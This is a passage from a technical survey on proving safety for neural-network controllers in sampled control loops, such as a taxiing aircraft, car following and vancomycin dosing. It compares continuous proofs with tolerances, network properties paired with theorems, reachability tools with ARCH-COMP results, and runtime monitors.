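They ran a version of the same analysis for controllers with a fixed clock:

| Controller | 1 Hz | 2 Hz | 10 Hz | 100 Hz | Continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells found safe | 90% | 89% | 76% | 0% | 84% |

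The fall to zero at 100 Hz comes from the analysis, not from worse steering. The graph records only which cell the aircraft is in, so every step can begin anywhere in that cell. Suppose the cells cover a strip 20 metres wide and are each about 16 centimetres across. With a heading error of 10 degrees, the aircraft drifts sideways by less than a centimetre in a hundredth of a second. But it might be at the edge of its cell, so the graph must include a transition to the next cell, and from there to the one after that a hundredth of a second later. In the graph the aircraft can therefore drift at almost 16 metres per second, although its true sideways speed is 0.87 metres per second.

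The figure for continuous control has not yet been proved. The uncertainty intervals are valid only if the network always stays within them, and ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues used two neural network verifiers to check this. The verifiers reached no result for about 80% of the cells, in many cases even after 12 hours. Most of the remaining cells passed, but in a few the network went about 5% beyond the interval. Widening all the intervals by 10% reduced the safe share only from 84% to 83%, which is encouraging, but the verifiers still reached no result for most of the cells.

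Transferring the result to an aircraft with a sampled controller would also require a safety margin, which one could get by repeating the search with the runway narrowed by ε on each side.

### A property of the network and a theorem about the loop

Another approach uses a verifier to check a property of the network alone and a theorem to show that every controller with this property keeps the loop safe.

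The running example, x′ = x + u, has a simple theorem of this kind. Suppose that the state has to stay between −1 and 1 and that readings are at most T seconds apart. While the controller holds a command u, the state moves in only one direction, so we only need to check where it would be after T seconds:

−1 ≤ e^T x + (e^T − 1)u ≤ 1.

If a controller's command meets this condition for every x between −1 and 1, a state that starts in that range is still there at every later reading. The network's command −2x meets the condition for every T up to ln 3, about 1.10 seconds. This argument doesn't use the continuous loop. The condition also tolerates some rounding error. With T = 0.1 and x = 1, every command from −20 to −1 meets it, so the network's command of −2 could be off by 1.

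Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, prove a much harder theorem about one car following another in a single lane. KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that contain differential equations. In the model, both cars move continuously. The rear car reads its surroundings at irregular intervals of at most T seconds and holds its chosen acceleration in between, unless it stops or reaches the speed limit.

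The rear car may choose that acceleration only if both cars would still stop without touching when the front car brakes as hard as it can and the rear car holds the acceleration for T seconds, then brakes with only its guaranteed braking force. Suppose both drive at 20 metres per second and brake at 5 metres per second squared. With T = 1, the rear car may hold its speed only if the gap is more than 20 metres, and may accelerate at 5 metres per second squared only if it is more than 45. With T = 0.1, these distances fall to 2 and about 4 metres. One theorem covers every value of T, and a slower controller has to keep a larger gap.

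Prebet and colleagues then looked for a network that meets the condition, but neither of the two they trained did. The second network had completed 1,000 simulations behind a braking car without crashing, but the verifier NCubeV found 11,059 regions of states where the network's choice breaks the condition. Simulations started from one state in each region produced 8,713 crashes when the front car braked and 4,852 when it drove normally.

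In 221 of these simulations, the rear car crashed even if it made an emergency stop, which the theorem rules out. Prebet and colleagues traced these crashes to the simulator, whose Euler steps were too coarse. The spurious crashes disappeared with a smaller integration step.

The theorem assumes exact arithmetic. The networks choose braking, coasting or accelerating by the highest score, so rounding can reverse a close decision. This matters only where the condition permits one of the two actions and forbids the other. Where it permits both, either choice is safe, whereas the branching condition in Hybrid CSP fails at every threshold between two actions.

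Strictly speaking, this proof does compare two systems. Prebet and colleagues prove that a more permissive model is safe and that it can do everything the model with a score-based controller can do. This relation is one-way and has a tolerance of zero.

The theorem is usually proved in one program and the network checked in another, so someone has to make sure that both use the same property. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) uses a language called Vehicle for this. An engineer writes the property once in Vehicle, which translates it into a training objective, a query for the network verifier Marabou and an assumption for a theorem prover.

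One of their examples is a car that a neural network keeps on a straight road in a shifting crosswind. If x₀ is the current reading of the car's position and x₁ the previous one, both within 3.25 of the centre, the network's output has to satisfy

|κ(x₀, x₁) + 2x₀ − x₁| < 1.25.

The network may therefore differ from the simple law x₁ − 2x₀ by up to 1.25. To allow for an output error η in the deployed network, it is enough to verify the original network against a bound of 1.25 − η. But the car in the model moves in discrete steps, so the proof does not cover what happens between steps.

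Their medical example does cover the time between readings. A network chooses doses of the antibiotic vancomycin from the patient's current drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The concentration must never exceed a limit C_safe. The proof goes as follows:

1. The device gives doses at regular intervals, and each interval is at least as long as a dose takes to reach its peak concentration.
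2. So when a new dose is due, the contributions of all earlier doses are already falling. Together they never again exceed the current concentration C.
3. The new dose adds at most its own peak.
4. If C plus that peak is at most C_safe for every C between 0 and C_safe, the concentration stays within the limit until the next dose, and the argument starts again.

Daggitt and colleagues proved the theorem, which holds for unlimited time, in about 1,200 lines of Rocq, a theorem prover. Marabou confirmed the property in step 4 for a ReLU network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. The Rocq proof uses Marabou's result as an axiom, so an error in Marabou would go unnoticed.

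When C equals C_safe, the only permitted dose is zero, so a deployed network that outputs even a tiny positive dose, for example because of rounding, violates the property. The model also assumes that the patient receives each dose at the moment of measurement.

| Proof | Covers time between readings | Sampling | Rounding in the network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing aircraft | Yes | None, acts at every instant | No | Safe from most cells, but the check on the network is incomplete |
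| Following car | Yes | Irregular, at most T apart | No | Theorem proved, both networks failed |
| Car in crosswind | No | Fixed step | No | Safe for unlimited time |
| Vancomycin | Yes | Fixed interval | No | Safe for unlimited time |

Only the taxiing study needs a sampling tolerance. The other models already contain a sampled controller, so only the output error remains, and verifying a stricter property can often account for it.

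### Following the sampled loop forward

Reachability tools can also analyse a sampled loop with a particular network. They start from a set of initial states and repeat the same calculation for each sampling period:

1. Bound the commands that the network can output for the states in the current set.
2. Enclose all the motion of the plant while it holds any of these commands, including the states between readings.
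3. Check that the enclosure contains no unsafe state.
4. Use the set of states at the end of the period as the next starting set.

To allow for rounding, one can widen the commands in the first step by η, as Nexus does.

Reachability is difficult because the tool must track which command belongs to which state. In the running example with τ = 0.1, states between −1 and 1 lead to commands between −2 and 2. If the tool stores only these two intervals, it must allow for state 1 with command 2, a pair that never occurs. The computed set then grows by a factor of 1.32 per period, the same as the error bound for Hybrid CSP, although the true set shrinks. Practical tools therefore use sets that record how the variables depend on each other.

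When the state has several dimensions, boxes lose information even without a controller. If the plant rotates a square of possible states by 90 degrees and the tool computes this in one step, the result fits exactly into a square of the original size. If the tool takes two steps of 45 degrees and draws a new upright box after each, the sides double. With 100 small steps they grow by a factor of 4.7. Drawing boxes more often therefore gives a worse result, and the tool has to draw many of them for a fast controller if it treats every reading as a separate step.

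*Verse* measures this effect on a loop with a position and a velocity. Its controller runs at 100 Hz for one second and is a simple proportional law, not a neural network. The sampling can go inside the program that simulates the motion, which makes the whole second a single continuous stretch. Alternatively, each reading can be a separate transition between modes, as in a transition system with one step per period. The size of a set here is the sum of its widths along the axes:

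| Treatment of the readings | Final size divided by initial size | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the continuous motion | 1.21 | 0.65 seconds |
| One transition per reading | 105 | 10.3 seconds |

With separate transitions, the final set was 87 times as large and the analysis took 16 times as long. When the actuator could move only in steps of 0.05, the set's size was 3.46 without separate transitions and 128 with them, so the jumps in the command enlarged the set far less than the extra enclosures did. A proof about a fast neural loop can therefore fail in such a tool solely because of how the engineer modeled the clock.

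### What reachability tools can prove

The ARCH workshop on verifying continuous and hybrid systems runs a yearly friendly competition with a category for neural controllers. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, describe how five tools did on 12 benchmark problems. Several problems have more than one network or specification, which gave CORA 23 cases. It proved 14, found violations in seven and could not decide two. These are some of its results:

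| Problem | State variables | Sampling periods | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | Proved | 3 seconds |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | Proved | 30 seconds |
| Robot navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 30 | Proved | 423 seconds |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | 30 | Proved | 2 seconds |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 500 | Proved for a smaller starting set | 241 seconds |
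| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | Undecided | 100 seconds |

The number of state variables explains little of the difference in difficulty. CORA easily handled the quadrotor, which has 12, but failed on the spacecraft, which has four. The spacecraft looked stable in simulation, but the computed set of states grew too large. Training had a large effect. CORA verified a navigation network trained on whole sets of states about 200 times as fast as one trained on single points.

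For the cart-pole system, CORA shrank the starting range of each of the four variables to 40% of its original width, which leaves less than 3% of the original volume.

The runs these proofs cover are also short. Every problem except the cart-pole problem lasts 50 sampling periods or fewer. Daggitt and colleagues' main criticism of reachability tools is that they rarely get beyond a few hundred steps.

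A reachability tool can sometimes prove safety for unlimited time. As Kresse and colleagues explain, it can stop as soon as the set at the end of a period lies inside the set at the beginning, because later periods add no new states. In the running example this happens after one period, when the interval from −1 to 1 has shrunk to ±0.895. On harder problems, the loop must shrink the set of states faster than the approximation error in the enclosures enlarges it.

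One tool in the 2025 competition, immrax, treated every network as if it acted continuously, without modeling the sampling. Its results differed from those of the other tools on two problems, a single pendulum and the attitude control of a rigid body. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues attribute the disagreement to this difference in the models. The pendulum's network updates 20 times per second, so sampling can affect a verification result even at a fairly fast rate.

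The 2026 competition again had 12 problems. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, list four tools, including CORA and immrax.

### Checking commands while the system runs

If no proof about the network succeeds, a program can check each command before it reaches the plant. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, the Simplex architecture. A learned controller normally runs the system, and a simple verified controller takes over when a monitor detects a problem.

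In the running example, the monitor would check whether the current state x and the network's command u satisfy −1 ≤ e^T x + (e^T − 1)u ≤ 1. If they do not, the program sends −2x instead.

VeriPhy, which Bohrer, Tan and colleagues presented in 2018, builds such a program from a model proved safe in KeYmaera X. A companion method, ModelPlex, turns the controller's permitted behaviour into a formula that relates the measured state to the command. VeriPhy compiles this formula and a fallback controller into an executable, with a proof that the safety guarantee still holds after compilation and under the computer's arithmetic.

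The proof does not involve the network itself. The monitor checks the command the network actually produced, so rounding errors, quantised weights and retraining cannot make the system unsafe. They can still change its behaviour. For example, a car may brake hard where the specified network would have coasted, and no ε bounds the difference.

Prebet and colleagues tested this kind of monitor on their first network, using a Python version without VeriPhy's guarantees about compiled code. When the front car braked, the network crashed in 996 of 1,000 simulations without the monitor and never crashed with it. There were also no crashes with a gentler method, which picks the network's highest-scoring permitted action instead of going straight to the fallback.

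All these simulations began in states from which the car could still stop in time. A monitor can't help once every command is unsafe. The monitor also relies on the plant model and on getting a reading at least every T seconds. ModelPlex can generate a second check that compares the plant's motion with the model, but in this study the simulator often deviated from the model. Prebet and colleagues relaxed the check because otherwise it would have switched the protection off in most situations.

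### Choosing between the routes

| Route | Duration of the guarantee | Source of excess caution | Work after retraining | Demands on the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous proof and a tolerance | Unlimited if the loop contracts | Assumes the largest command error throughout | Bound the change in the output, or start again | Lipschitz output and a contracting loop |
| Reachable sets | Fixed, unless the sets stop growing | Enclosure errors add up | Repeat the calculation | Outputs that a tool can bound closely |
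| Network property and theorem | Usually unlimited | Rejects safe networks that lack the property | Check the property again | The property must hold throughout the safe region |
| Runtime monitor | Unlimited | Overrides some safe commands | None | None, but a safe fallback must exist |

For a single safety requirement, a direct proof can be much less cautious than a comparison. Take the version of the running example with a delay of 0.02 seconds and an output error of 0.01, which the comparison could not prove safe with a margin of 0.05 at any sampling rate. Suppose the unsafe states are those beyond 1.05 in either direction. With τ = 0.1 and starting states between −1 and 1, a direct proof takes only a few lines:

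1. Every reading after the start is at most 0.984 in size, as the plant's equation shows.
2. For 0.02 seconds after a reading, the old command is still in force. It is at most 2.01 in size, so the state can reach at most e^0.02 × 0.984 + (e^0.02 − 1) × 2.01, which is 1.045.
3. The new command then moves the state in one direction until the next reading, where it is again at most 0.984 in size.
4. Before the first reading after the start, the state stays between −1 and 1, because the command in force already matches the starting state.

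The state therefore never exceeds 1.045, so the loop is safe. The comparison failed because it treats every difference between the two loops as a possible danger. Most of that difference arises when both states are well inside the safe range, where it does no harm.

But this proof settles only one question. A tolerance settles many, because it compares the two loops at every moment. Without the delay and the output error, the sampled loop with τ = 0.1 stays within 0.039 of the continuous one. If both start at 1, the continuous state is e^(−t), and several facts about the sampled loop follow at once:

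- It is below 0.2 after two seconds, since e^(−2) + 0.039 is 0.174.
- It never falls below −0.05.
- From four seconds on, it is within 0.06 of zero.

Knowing that the state stays between −1 and 1 does not prove that the system meets any of these requirements. A team using a property and a theorem would need a new theorem for each requirement, and probably a new check on the network. A team can also use stored reachable sets to answer further questions, but only for the starting states and time span of the original calculation.

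Comparing the two systems also makes it easier to change the hardware. If a manufacturer puts the same controller on three different processors, one proof about the continuous specification can cover all three, with a separate tolerance for each. The proof also still applies after a small update to the network, as long as the margin is large enough to cover the change in the network's output, which counts as an output error.

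These advantages depend on having a contraction rate and a proof with margin to spare, and most neural loops still have neither. The disagreement over the pendulum in the 2025 competition would make a good test case. A tool has already analysed the continuous version, and a proved tolerance for 20 updates per second would determine how much of that result applies to the sampled version.
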